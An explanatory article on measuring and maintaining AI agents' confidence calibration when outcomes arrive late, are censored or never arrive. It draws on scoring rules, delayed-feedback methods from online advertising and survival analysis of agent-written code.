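# Keeping an AI agent's confidence calibrated when outcomes arrive late or never

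## Calibrated confidence and the ways an outcome can go missing

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she gave a 60% chance of rain. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, but it now also applies to AI agents. These are programs, most of them built on large language models, that take actions as well as answer questions. They might pay an invoice, merge a change into a codebase, or renew a prescription. Each action has some probability of being right, which the agent either states or implies by going ahead. The people who run the agent use this probability to choose which decisions a person should review first.

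Checking calibration requires outcomes, meaning whatever eventually shows whether a decision was right. A recorded outcome is also called a label. A weather forecaster learns the outcome of every forecast within a day. An agent's outcomes may take months to arrive, exist for only some of its decisions, or never exist. When outcomes are missing, how much we can still check depends on why they are missing.

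### Measuring calibration

Write c for the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The definition in Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, is then Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the agent uses. Take an invented agent that reads suppliers' invoices and proposes to pay them, stating each time the probability that the payment is correct. After 1,000 invoices, with every outcome in, its record might be this:

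| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Frequency right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 392 | 98% | 1 point too confident |
| 96% | 300 | 273 | 91% | 5 points too confident |
| 80% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 2 points too confident |
| 60% | 100 | 64 | 64% | 4 points too cautious |

The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap, weighted by each row's share of the decisions. Here it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.7 points.

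Real agents state many different numbers, so an analyst has to group them into bins first. Lin and colleagues point out that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or equal counts, can change which of two methods looks better. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an extreme example. Half the cases always turn out right and half always wrong, and a forecaster who says 50% every time has a calibration error of zero. If she instead says 50.1% for the cases that turn out right and 49.9% for those that turn out wrong, her forecasts are slightly better, but the measured error rises to 49.9 percentage points because the cases at each stated value are now either 100% or 0% right.

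A worse problem is that an agent can be perfectly calibrated by this measure without helping anyone pick out doubtful invoices. Of the 1,000 invoices, 885 were right, so an agent that reported 88.5% confidence for every invoice would have an expected calibration error of zero.

### Scores that a constant forecast cannot win

The usual fix is a proper scoring rule, which is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports her true belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is q and states p. Her expected score is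 q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her forecast affects only the first term, which is zero only when p = q, so she gets the best expected score by stating what she believes.

Averaged over many decisions, the Brier score splits into three parts, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

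Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the rows spread around the overall 88.5%, so it is higher when an agent can tell good invoices from bad ones. Uncertainty is 0.885 × 0.115 and depends only on the invoices. For the invoice agent, the sum is 0.0010 − 0.0120 + 0.1018 = 0.0908. The constant forecast has perfect reliability but no resolution, so its score is just the uncertainty term, 0.1018, which is rightly worse than the agent's.

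The logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, leads to the same conclusion here (0.310 against 0.357). It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score, which can never exceed 1. A wrong payment at 99% confidence scores 4.6 and one at 99.9% scores 6.9, and there is no upper limit. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice between rules should depend on the consequences of errors.

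### When acting alone pays

In practice, an agent's confidence often determines whether it acts without review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the agent acts on answers that score above a threshold and passes the rest to a reviewer. The best value for this autonomy threshold depends on costs. Suppose a wrong payment costs $900 and a review costs $45. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p) × $900 on average. This is less than $45 only when p is above 0.95, so the threshold should be 95%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the general rule that the best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, provided the probabilities are calibrated.

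The invoice agent's confidence is off by only 2.7 points on average. Under the 95% rule, it pays the invoices in the top two rows of the table without review. In the 99% row, 8 errors cost 7,200 dollars where 400 reviews would have cost 18,000, a saving of 10,800. In the 96% row, 27 errors cost 24,300 dollars where 300 reviews would have cost 13,500, a loss of 10,800 that offsets the saving. Including reviews of the remaining 300 invoices, the firm spends 45,000 dollars, the same as having a person check all 1,000. The five-point gap between confidence and accuracy in the 96% row, just above the threshold, cancels the whole benefit of skipping reviews.

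Near the threshold, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 9 dollars a decision, and the cost of a steady bias grows faster than the bias itself. An agent that is overconfident by 2 points effectively uses a threshold of 93%. At 4 points it uses 91%, so it lets through more decisions, and the extra ones are less accurate. If 1,000 decisions fall within each percentage point of true accuracy, the 2-point bias costs 18,000 dollars and the 4-point bias costs 72,000. Underconfidence of the same size costs as much because it leads to needless reviews. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with bias in either direction. In their tests, models tended towards overconfidence in about two thirds of the pairings of model and condition.

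Gopalan and Hu show that, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, taking a forecast at face value loses at most twice its expected calibration error, compared with the best possible use of the same forecast. For the invoice agent, that maximum loss is 48.60 dollars a decision. The actual loss is 10.80 dollars, which the firm would save by sending the 96% row to review.

The analysis so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) asks evaluators to count the machine errors that reviewers accept and the correct outputs that they needlessly change. If 2% of reviewed invoices still go wrong, the expected loss adds 18 dollars to the 45-dollar cost of a review, for a total of 63 dollars, and the threshold drops to 93%.

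### Four ways to lose an outcome

Every figure so far assumed a complete record. Missing outcomes make the measured frequencies noisier. With 300 outcomes, the frequency in the 96% row has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a five-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 30 outcomes, the standard error is about 5 points and the gap could easily be chance. A more serious problem is that the remaining outcomes may be unrepresentative.

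In the simplest situation, the outcome arrives late. A bank may approve a card payment and confirm only weeks later that it was fraudulent. Until then, the decision is a pending case, meaning its outcome has not been recorded but still could be.

Observation can also stop too early. Suppose a study of merged code ends 90 days after a change went in, and the change is still there. The analyst knows only that its lifetime is at least 90 days. This case is censored, meaning that observation ended before the event of interest, but the analyst can still use the 90-day minimum.

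With selective outcomes, the decision determines whether the outcome is observed. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans. It could learn about applicants it would otherwise reject by approving a few of them at random, but it would have to pay for the defaults.

An outcome is indeterminate when an action removes any chance of ever observing it. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies, and nobody can ever find out whether she would have woken.

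Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, put most of this into one expression, the observation mask. For a decision at time k, with delay Δ, the mask at time t is

O(t) = 1 if k + Δ ≤ t and A = 1; otherwise O(t) = 0.

Here A is 1 if a label ever comes and 0 if it never does. A pending case has A = 1 and a delay that hasn't ended. A refused loan has A = 0, but a different lending policy could have made it 1. An indeterminate outcome has A = 0 under any policy that people would accept. When observation is cut short, the mask must also include the time C at which it stopped. The label then appears only if k + Δ ≤ C as well. If it doesn't appear, the analyst still knows that Δ exceeds C − k.

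An earlier survey, *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021), has no separate A and treats a label that never arrives as having an infinite delay. Prati and de Faria keep A separate from the delay because the bias depends more on why a label is missing than on the timing. But when labels come from outside, as complaints and chargebacks do, nobody knows A in advance, and a label that is still on its way looks the same as one that will never arrive.

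### What the gaps depend on

Statisticians sort missing data into three mechanisms, with names that take some getting used to.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if the chance that an outcome is missing doesn't depend on the case. A random audit creates this pattern deliberately by checking the true outcomes of cases picked by chance, whatever the agent decided. Auditing 100 of the 1,000 invoices would give an unbiased but noisy estimate of the share that were right, averaging 88.5% with a standard error of about 3 points.

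Outcomes are *missing at random* if the gaps depend on things in the record, such as the features of the case or the agent's confidence, but not on the outcome itself once those are known. Suppose the firm follows up only the invoices that the agent paid alone. It then has outcomes for the top two rows of the table and none for the others. The agent was right on 95% of those 700 payments, which overstates its overall accuracy of 88.5%. But the frequencies within the two rows, 98% and 91%, are still correct, so the firm can check calibration for the payments the agent makes alone. It can't check the other two rows, and reweighting won't help, because, as Prati and de Faria stress, a correction only works for cases that had some chance of getting a label.

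Outcomes are *missing not at random* if whether they are missing depends on the outcome itself, even among cases that look identical on record. Delay can easily cause this. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 payments and gets 900 right. Within a week, 80% of the wrong ones have come to light, but the firm has confirmed only 20% of the right ones. The firm then has 80 known failures and 180 known successes, so the agent appears to be right 69% of the time instead of 90%. Early labels over-represent whichever class is confirmed faster, and any recalibration fitted to them will have the same bias.

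The recorded outcomes cannot show which of the last two mechanisms is at work, because the evidence would be in the missing labels. Someone has to argue the point from knowledge of the process, or collect some of those labels.

### What silence counts as

Many systems assign a default label to any case with no reported outcome instead of treating the outcome as missing. The direction of the resulting bias depends on which label is the default.

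In online advertising, a click with no purchase yet counts as a failure. If 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase and half of those purchases have happened so far, the measured rate is 5%. Agents usually get the opposite default, and an action that nobody has contested counts as a success. If only 9 of the 27 wrong payments in the 96% row have been discovered, the row appears to be 97% right. An agent that is five points overconfident then looks slightly underconfident, and a manager might reasonably lower the threshold. Both defaults undercount the outcome that produces a signal when it happens. That outcome is a purchase in advertising, which makes the estimated success rate too low, and an error for agents, which makes it too high.

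If only complaints ever arrive, leaving out the silent cases would reduce the record to the 9 known errors, and the agent would score 0%. The analyst also can't test the agent's forecasts by filling the gap with its own probabilities, because a pending case at 96% would count as 0.96 of a success and match its forecast by construction.

### Three kinds of drift

A complete and unbiased record still describes the past. Suppose the invoice agent was calibrated last spring, when 10% of invoices were faulty.

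Input drift is a change in the kind of cases that arrive. For example, the firm opens a branch in Brazil, and Portuguese invoices go from rare to common. If the agent's confidence was already calibrated on those invoices, it remains calibrated. But Gopalan and Hu emphasise that calibration is a guarantee on average, so an agent can be badly miscalibrated on a small group without the overall figure showing it until the group grows.

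Concept drift is a change in how outcomes depend on the features of a case. For example, once fraudsters learn to copy a trusted supplier's template, an invoice that looks the same as earlier ones is more likely to be fake.

Base-rate shift is a change in how common an outcome is overall, while faulty and sound invoices each go on looking as they did. Suppose the faulty share doubles to 20%. The odds of a fault rise from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4, a factor of 2.25, and the odds for every single invoice rise by the same factor. An invoice at 96% had odds of 1 to 24 of being faulty; they are now 2.25 to 24, so the right confidence is about 91%. The agent has not changed and would still pay it unreviewed. (Strictly, this too alters how likely a fault is given the features, but by one common factor, so anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for it.)

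Input drift can show up as soon as it begins, because comparing new invoices with old ones doesn't require outcomes. Concept drift may leave the invoices looking the same. If a wrong payment takes 60 days to surface, the most recent decisions with reliable outcomes are two months old, so they don't reflect a change that began last week.

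## Online advertising: purchases that arrive days after the click

Many online advertisers pay only when someone buys. The company that places their ads estimates how likely each click is to lead to a purchase and uses that estimate to bid for ad space. If a purchase earns the company 50 dollars, a click with a 10% chance of leading to one is worth 5 dollars, and a forecast of 12% makes the company overpay by a dollar. The bid depends on the probability itself, so ranking the clicks correctly is not enough.

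A purchase may follow a click within milliseconds or take months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). Firms therefore set a cut-off, 30 days in most of the data below, and count a click as a failure if no purchase has come by then. Waiting for the cut-off would settle every outcome, but campaigns and shoppers change faster than that, so firms retrain their models daily or even hourly, while many recent clicks are still pending.

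### How long to wait

Firms usually label a recent click by setting a fixed waiting window. When the window closes, they record a success if a purchase has come in and a failure if none has. If the person buys later, the click is a false negative because it has already been recorded as a failure.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, report how quickly purchases arrive in a log of clicks from the advertising company Criteo, which Tien (2014), in *Criteo releases its first public dataset*, made available to researchers. In the version that Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, used, 22.7% of clicks lead to a purchase within 30 days. Together, these figures give the cost of each window:

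| Window | Share of purchases seen | Measured purchase rate | Silent clicks that still lead to a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 42% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 day | 61% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| 7 days | 81% | 18.4% | 5.3% |
| 30 days | 100% | 22.7% | none |

Labels taken 30 days after the click are correct but describe last month's shoppers, while labels taken after 30 minutes describe today's shoppers but show less than half the true purchase rate. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) call this the dilemma of delayed feedback, and ignoring it can do more harm than not retraining. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the first part of the log, then left it unchanged and updated a copy every hour with labels taken within an hour of the click. On later clicks, the unchanged model had an average logarithmic score of 0.401 and the updated copy 0.545, where lower is better.

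In theory, the best window can be a moderate one. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proves that such a window can beat immediate labels when the period for collecting data is fixed. It also shows that if successes and failures take equally long to appear, a missing outcome is no evidence either way, and a log with 30% of its labels is roughly as informative as a fully labeled log 30% of its size. In advertising, however, only a purchase produces an outcome record, so each day without one makes a purchase less likely.

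### A purchase probability joined to a delay

Olivier Chapelle of Criteo modeled delayed purchases in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). In his model, a click eventually leads to a purchase with probability p. If it does, the delay follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so the chance that the purchase has not arrived after time e is exp(−e/m).

A click can be silent at time e because no purchase will ever come, which has probability 1 − p, or because the purchase will take longer than e, which has probability p × exp(−e/m). Adding the two gives

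Pr(silent after e) = 1 − p + p × exp(−e/m).

A click whose purchase came after a delay d contributes p × exp(−d/m)/m instead. The analyst multiplies these terms over all the clicks in the log and looks for the p and m that make the product largest. In practice, both vary with the features of the click. After training, the firm discards the delay model and uses only the purchase model on new clicks.

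Take clicks with p = 10% and a mean delay of 5 days, and look at them after 2 days. By then 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%, of the buyers have bought, so the measured purchase rate is 3.3%. A model that stated 10% is perfectly calibrated, yet it looks three times too confident. For a click that is still silent, the chance of a later purchase is

0.10 × 0.670 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.670) = 6.9%.

Fitting the model amounts to counting that click as 6.9% of a success. The original 10% would be too high, because a purchase becomes less likely after two days without one. By then, 3.3% of all clicks have led to a purchase, and 6.9% of the other 96.7% are still expected to, for a total of 10%.

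The analyst has to fit p and m together. If she averaged the delays of the purchases seen so far, she would get 0.9 days instead of 5, because the slow buyers have not bought yet.

The model also allows an early check. For 10,000 of these clicks, it predicts 330 purchases by day 2, with a standard error of 18. A count of 250 would be a clear warning four weeks before the last label is due, although the count alone wouldn't show whether p or m was wrong.

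A single exponential curve fits real delays badly. A curve with a mean of 4.2 days would match the 81% of Criteo purchases that arrive within a week, but it would put only 0.5% of all purchases in the first half-hour, when 42% actually arrive. Letting m vary from click to click helps because it mixes fast and slow curves, but Chen and colleagues had trouble getting the model to converge on their much larger log from the shopping site Taobao. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) presents a model that estimates the curve from the data without assuming a shape. It predicted purchases better than the exponential version on a real dataset.

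*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) estimates purchase probability without a delay curve. It divides the waiting time into periods and estimates, for each period, the chance of a purchase among clicks that have not yet led to one. A click counts as a failure for a period only once that period has passed without a purchase, which avoids false negatives. If the chances in three periods are 5%, 3% and 2.3%, the probability of no purchase is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.977 = 0.90, and the purchase probability is 10%. Kaplan–Meier curves, a standard tool for measuring how long things last, use the same multiplication. The estimate for the first period can use yesterday's clicks, but the estimate for the last period needs clicks that are weeks old.

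### Reweighting the early labels

Importance weighting keeps the early labels, including false negatives, and changes how much each record counts. A record's weight is the ratio of how often such a record should occur to how often it occurs in the training log.

The simplest version, from *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), has no waiting window. It logs every click immediately as a failure, then adds a second record, a success, when a purchase arrives. If 10 of 100 clicks lead to purchases, the log contains 110 records, and the measured purchase rate is 10/110, or 9.1%, instead of 10%. To correct this, the method weights each success by 1 + p = 1.1 and each failure by (1 − p)(1 + p) = 0.99, where p is the true purchase rate. The weighted totals are 11 for successes and 99 for failures, which gives a rate of 10%. Since p is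 unknown during training, the training procedure has to use its current estimate.

This method needs no delay curve, but it does need steady traffic, because it uses today's purchases from earlier clicks to stand in for the purchases that today's clicks will bring later. It also assumes that the mix of features stays roughly unchanged even though buyers now appear twice. Yang and colleagues reduce the duplication by waiting a short while before recording each click and adding a second record only for purchases that arrive after the wait. In *Real Negatives Matter*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) instead enter every click a second time once its outcome is final, whether or not it led to a purchase, which keeps the mix of features unchanged.

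Chen and colleagues object that all these schemes treat a late buyer's first record as a genuine failure. Their own method, DEFUSE, gives that record separate treatment. Suppose 4 of the 10 buyers purchase within the window and 6 later, which makes 106 records:

| Record | Number | Counts as | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase within the window | 4 | success | 1.06 | 4.24 |
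| Late purchase, on arrival | 6 | success | 1 | 6 |
| Late buyer's first record | 6 | success | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Click with no purchase ever | 90 | failure | 1.06 | 95.4 |

The successes add up to 10.6 out of 106, or 10%. The 0.06 is the probability that a click leads to a late purchase. Nobody can tell the records in the last two rows apart at training time, so a helper model estimates the chance that a silent click belongs to a late buyer. DEFUSE then splits each silent record in that proportion. The result depends on how accurate the helper model is, and DEFUSE still assumes that the mix of features stays the same.

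With exact weights, the older schemes also get 10% from these 106 records, by weighting each success 1.06 and each of the 96 apparent failures 0.994. The objection to them is therefore weaker than it looks, and any advantage of DEFUSE must come from how it behaves when the weights are estimates.

### Correcting the labels

*Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents ULC, a method that changes the training labels. ULC counts a click with no purchase yet as w of a success and 1 − w of a failure, where w is the probability that the click will still lead to a purchase. The 6.9% in Chapelle's model has the same role, but ULC gets w from a separate classifier and doesn't need a delay curve. Wang and colleagues prove that, if w is exact, training on these fractional labels is equivalent, on average, to training on the true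 ones.

To train the classifier, they pretend that the log ended at an earlier cutoff, say a week before it did. They take the clicks that had not led to a purchase by then and look up which ones did in the week since. This assumes that today's clicks without a purchase will turn into purchases as last week's did, and that a week is long enough. The training data labels anyone who takes longer as someone who never buys. Moving the cutoff further back catches more of these buyers but makes the examples older, and on Criteo's data about a week worked best. The classifier is weakest on slow buyers. It scored a late buyer above a non-buyer 87% of the time for the fastest fifth of late purchases and 78% for the slowest fifth.

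### Results on Criteo's clicks

Wang and colleagues trained on three weeks of clicks. In their main comparison, the model trained on uncorrected labels had a logarithmic score of 0.451, and the one trained on the true labels had 0.403. Chapelle's model closed 26% of that gap, and ULC closed 84%.

These corrections work less well when the model is older. *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) left 14 days between the training data and the test. Both Chapelle's model and ULC then ranked buyers above non-buyers less reliably than a model with no correction, although their logarithmic scores were better. Ding and colleagues instead wait for the late purchases. When one arrives, they calculate how the model's parameters would have differed if the label had been right from the start, and adjust them directly. The adjustment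 took 15 seconds, compared with 23 minutes to train the model. Their method performed better than both of the others, partly because it uses late purchases that the others don't.

A broad comparison from 2026 comes from Li and colleagues at the video company Kuaishou, who put ten earlier methods and their own through the same hourly replay of 30 days of clicks. The table gives a selection:

| Method | Logarithmic score | Share of the gap closed |
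|---|---|---|
| Labels at one hour, uncorrected | 0.3996 | 0% |
| Chapelle's delay model | 0.3970 | 24% |
| DEFUSE | 0.3933 | 59% |
| ULC | 0.3928 | 64% |
| Ding and colleagues | 0.3924 | 68% |
| Several waiting windows combined | 0.3922 | 70% |
| TWICE | 0.3901 | 90% |
| True 30-day labels | 0.3890 | 100% |

Their own method, TWICE, performs best here and on their company's data. It trains the purchase model on recent clicks, multiplying p by the share of buyers expected to buy within the first hour. It trains the delay model separately, on purchases as they arrive. A later method by Tejera Vicente and colleagues matched an older importance-weighting method on the logarithmic score, but they did not compare it with TWICE.

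Many of these papers lead with ranking scores, which don't measure calibration, since doubling every probability would leave the ranking unchanged. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the method of Gu and colleagues ranked buyers better than the model without updates, but its logarithmic score was much worse, 0.480 against 0.401. When only purchases within a day counted as successes, DEFUSE closed 95% of the gap in ranking, but its logarithmic score was also worse than that of the model without updates, 0.309 against 0.300.

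### When purchases slow down

All these methods have trouble telling a slower outcome from a rarer one. As Li and colleagues point out, the early purchase rate is the final rate multiplied by the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, and only this product can be estimated from early labels. For example, a purchase rate of 3.3% after two days fits a final rate of 10% with a mean delay of 5 days just as well as it fits a final rate of 20% with a mean delay of 11 days.

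The exact times of the early purchases help a little in distinguishing the two explanations. Under the first, 55% of the purchases seen by day 2 would have come on day 1, compared with 52% under the second. With 330 purchases, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so the two explanations are nearly indistinguishable. The comparison also assumes that the delays follow an exponential distribution.

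Suppose the true purchase rate stays at 10% but the mean delay grows from 5 days to 10, perhaps because shoppers now wait for payday. After two days the measured rate is 1.8%. An analyst who still uses the old delay curve divides this by 33%, the share of purchases the curve predicts within two days, and estimates a final rate of 5.5%. She would then cut the purchase model's forecasts almost in half, even though they were calibrated.

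Conversely, a change in traffic can make the delays seem to change when they haven't. Suppose half of all buyers take one day and half take ten, and the number of clicks doubled five days ago. Today's fast purchases come from clicks made after the doubling and the slow ones from clicks made before it, so two thirds of today's purchases are fast. TWICE corrects for this by weighting each possible delay by the number of purchases that the clicks from that many days ago should eventually produce. In an eight-day live test on a tenth of the traffic, scored after every click was at least 30 days old, the ratio of predicted to actual purchases moved from 0.961 to 0.990. That is good calibration overall, though overpredictions and underpredictions could still be canceling out.

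The correction assumes that delays stay constant within each group of similar clicks, so a real slowdown would still cause errors. Gaikwad's guarantees assume that the learner already has the right probability for each case with no recorded outcome, and he leaves open when the data are sufficient to estimate it. The reliable remedy is to wait until clicks from the suspect period are old enough for their purchases to have arrived. Until then, a drift alarm based on early labels can show that something has changed, but not what.

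### Actions that nobody has contested yet

An agent's operator can use the same delay model by treating the discovery of an error, rather than a purchase, as the delayed event. Suppose the 300 invoices that the agent paid at 96% confidence are now 12 days old, and 9 of the payments have turned out wrong. If wrong payments take 30 days on average to surface, 33% of them should have surfaced by now. The operator divides 9 by 0.33 and estimates 27 errors in all, which means the agent is right about 91% of the time. Counting the other 291 payments as correct would give 97%.

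With only 9 known errors, the estimate of 27 has a standard error of about 9. The 9 errors still cast doubt on the agent's 96% confidence. If that figure were accurate, about 4 errors should have surfaced, and 9 or more would surface by chance only about 2% of the time.

The model also estimates the probability that each uncontested payment is wrong. A payment that started with a 9% chance of being wrong has a 6.2% chance after 12 days without being contested and a 1.3% chance after 60. If a review costs 45 dollars and an error costs 900, a late review is worth its cost for roughly the first 19 days, as long as the firm could still recover the whole payment.

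The operator needs a delay curve from payments old enough that nearly all their errors have had time to surface. She also needs to know whether complaints now arrive faster or slower. If a backlog in the suppliers' accounts departments doubles the mean delay to 60 days, only about 5 of the 27 errors will have surfaced by day 12. Using the old curve, she would estimate 15 errors in total, a rate of 5%, and an overconfident agent would appear almost calibrated.

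Advertising systems also log nearly every purchase eventually, while most agents have no such complete record of outcomes. No one ever notices some wrong payments, for example. If suppliers and auditors eventually catch only 60% of them, the estimate of 27 covers only the errors that someone will report, and the true number is 45. Waiting longer won't reveal the other 18. The operator can estimate them only by auditing a random sample of the uncontested payments.

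## Merged code from AI agents: measuring how long it lasts

A coding agent usually delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge into their code. Someone may have to revert or repair a bad change months after it is merged. Usually nothing happens after a good change, so most of the code is still in place when a study ends and could still go wrong. Chapelle's advertising model handled outcomes that had not yet arrived by assuming that the delays followed a particular distribution. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed largely for medical trials where many patients are still alive at the end, can do without that assumption.

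### Ten merged changes

Suppose we want to estimate the share of an agent's merged changes that developers revert within 30 days. The agent has merged ten changes. Developers reverted one on day 10 and another on day 30. Three others were still in place but only 20 days old when the study ended, so they are censored. The remaining five were still in place after day 30.

Counting the three young changes as successes gives a failure rate of 2 out of 10, or 20%. That is too low, because none of the three has been through days 21 to 30 yet. Dropping them gives 2 out of 7, or 29%, which is too high because it ignores the 20 days that each of them lasted.

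The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses every change for as long as she could observe it. On day 10 all ten changes were in place and developers reverted one, so 9/10 survived. On day 30 she was still observing six, and developers reverted one of those, so 5/6 survived. The product is 0.9 × 0.833 = 0.75, so the estimated share of reverts is 25%. In general, the share surviving to time t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

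with one factor for each day up to t that had a revert. Here d is the number of reverts that day, and n is the number of changes still in place and under observation just before.

The estimate is also 25% if the six changes left on day 30 stand in for the three that dropped out, which is the idea behind censoring weights. Each of the six then counts as 1.5 changes. The earlier revert counts as 1 and the revert among the six counts as 1.5, for a total of 2.5 out of 10.

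With only ten changes, the standard error is 16 percentage points. The estimate also assumes that the young changes will fail as often as older ones did at the same age. If the agent switched to a new model three weeks ago, the young changes may fail at a different rate.

### Comparing agents with people

Analysts compare two groups of code by their hazard, the chance that developers modify a still-untouched line in a given period. If developers modify 10 of every 1,000 untouched human lines in a week and 8 of every 1,000 untouched agent lines, the agent-to-human hazard ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the agent's lines last longer.

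Cox regression estimates this ratio without a model of how the hazard rises or falls over time. Suppose a project has 60 untouched human lines and 40 untouched agent lines when someone modifies one of them. The chance that it is an agent line is 40% if the hazard ratio is 1, and 40 × 0.83 / (60 + 40 × 0.83), or 36%, if the ratio is 0.83. For each modification in the data, the analyst calculates the chance that the line would come from the group it did, then picks the ratio that makes the product of these chances largest. A busy week cancels out because it raises the hazard for both groups by the same factor. The analyst can restrict each comparison to lines from the same project, so that agents' code doesn't seem shorter-lived merely because agents work on projects that rewrite everything quickly.

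Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, applied this method to AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. To find out whether developers soon have to replace the code that agents write, they tracked 648,959 lines of human and agent code in 215 repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history). They followed each line until someone first changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. About two thirds of the human lines and slightly more of the agоnts' lines were still untouched by then.

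When every pull request counted equally, the agents' code lasted somewhat longer than human code in the same repositories (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). When every line counted equally, there was no clear difference (hazard ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). The two results differ because a few pull requests are enormous. One contributed over 40% of all the lines by Devin, an agent to which teams delegate whole tasks.

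The ratio also changed with the age of the code, from 1.01 in the first two weeks to 0.65 after day 90. Anyone who had stopped measuring after two weeks would have found almost no difference.

### Hundreds of thousands of lines, far fewer independent facts

The same team returned to these lines in November. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of the analysis, which they call specifications. Each combines a way of following lines through later edits, a unit to count, a definition of modification, and a choice between comparing code across all repositories or only within them. They treated Devin separately from four agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. That makes 22 specifications for each row of this table, which counts the statistically significant results:

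| Code | Comparison | Lines treated as independent | Errors clustered by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | across repositories | 21 last longer, 1 shorter | 13 last longer, 0 shorter |
| Supervised agents | within repositories | 21 last longer, 1 shorter | 11 last longer, 1 shorter |
| Devin | across repositories | 5 last longer, 15 shorter | 1 lasts longer, 3 shorter |
| Devin | within repositories | 11 last longer, 7 shorter | none |

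The last two columns show the same estimates with different margins of error. One commit (a saved set of edits) can change hundreds of lines. In one repository, a single commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Treating those lines as independent counts one developer's decision as 128 pieces of evidence. Clustering the errors by repository accounts for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

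For Devin's lines across repositories, clustering raises the standard error of the log hazard ratio from 0.008 to 0.38, so the data carry about as much information as 200 independent lines. The estimated ratio stays at 0.90, but its interval widens from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels among pull requests 500 times to see what chance alone would produce. In 35% of the shuffles, Devin's code changed sooner in at least three of the 22 specifications, so the three found in the real data are weak evidence that it does change sooner. The supervised agents' code lasted longer in more specifications than chance would explain. The lack of any difference for Devin within repositories is also weak evidence that no difference exists, because only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, and a comparison that small can reliably detect only about a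 threefold difference.

### Code that disappears for other reasons

In the example of ten changes, the three young ones dropped out of the study. If the team had instead replaced them on day 20 while rebuilding a feature, nobody could have reverted them after that, so the share of changes reverted by day 30 would be 2 out of 10, or 20%. Treating the three as censored would still give 25%, because the Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that they could have been reverted later.

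Statisticians call such events competing risks. Cumulative incidence is the right calculation here, and it adds up the reverts that actually occur. Developers revert 10% of the changes on day 10. Just before day 30, 60% are still in place, and developers then revert one in six of those, which adds another 10% of the original changes. The Fine–Gray model, a variant of Cox regression, compares groups on this measure.

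Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, used both kinds of regression on code merged into 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, agents' lines changed about as fast as people's, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 and an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. The raw survival rate was higher for agents' lines, at 76% against 66% for people's, probably in part because the agents' lines had had less time to change.

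The difference appeared in changes made for corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts), where the agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 1.49 compared with human lines. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines, a large relative difference but only 13 more lines in every 1,000.

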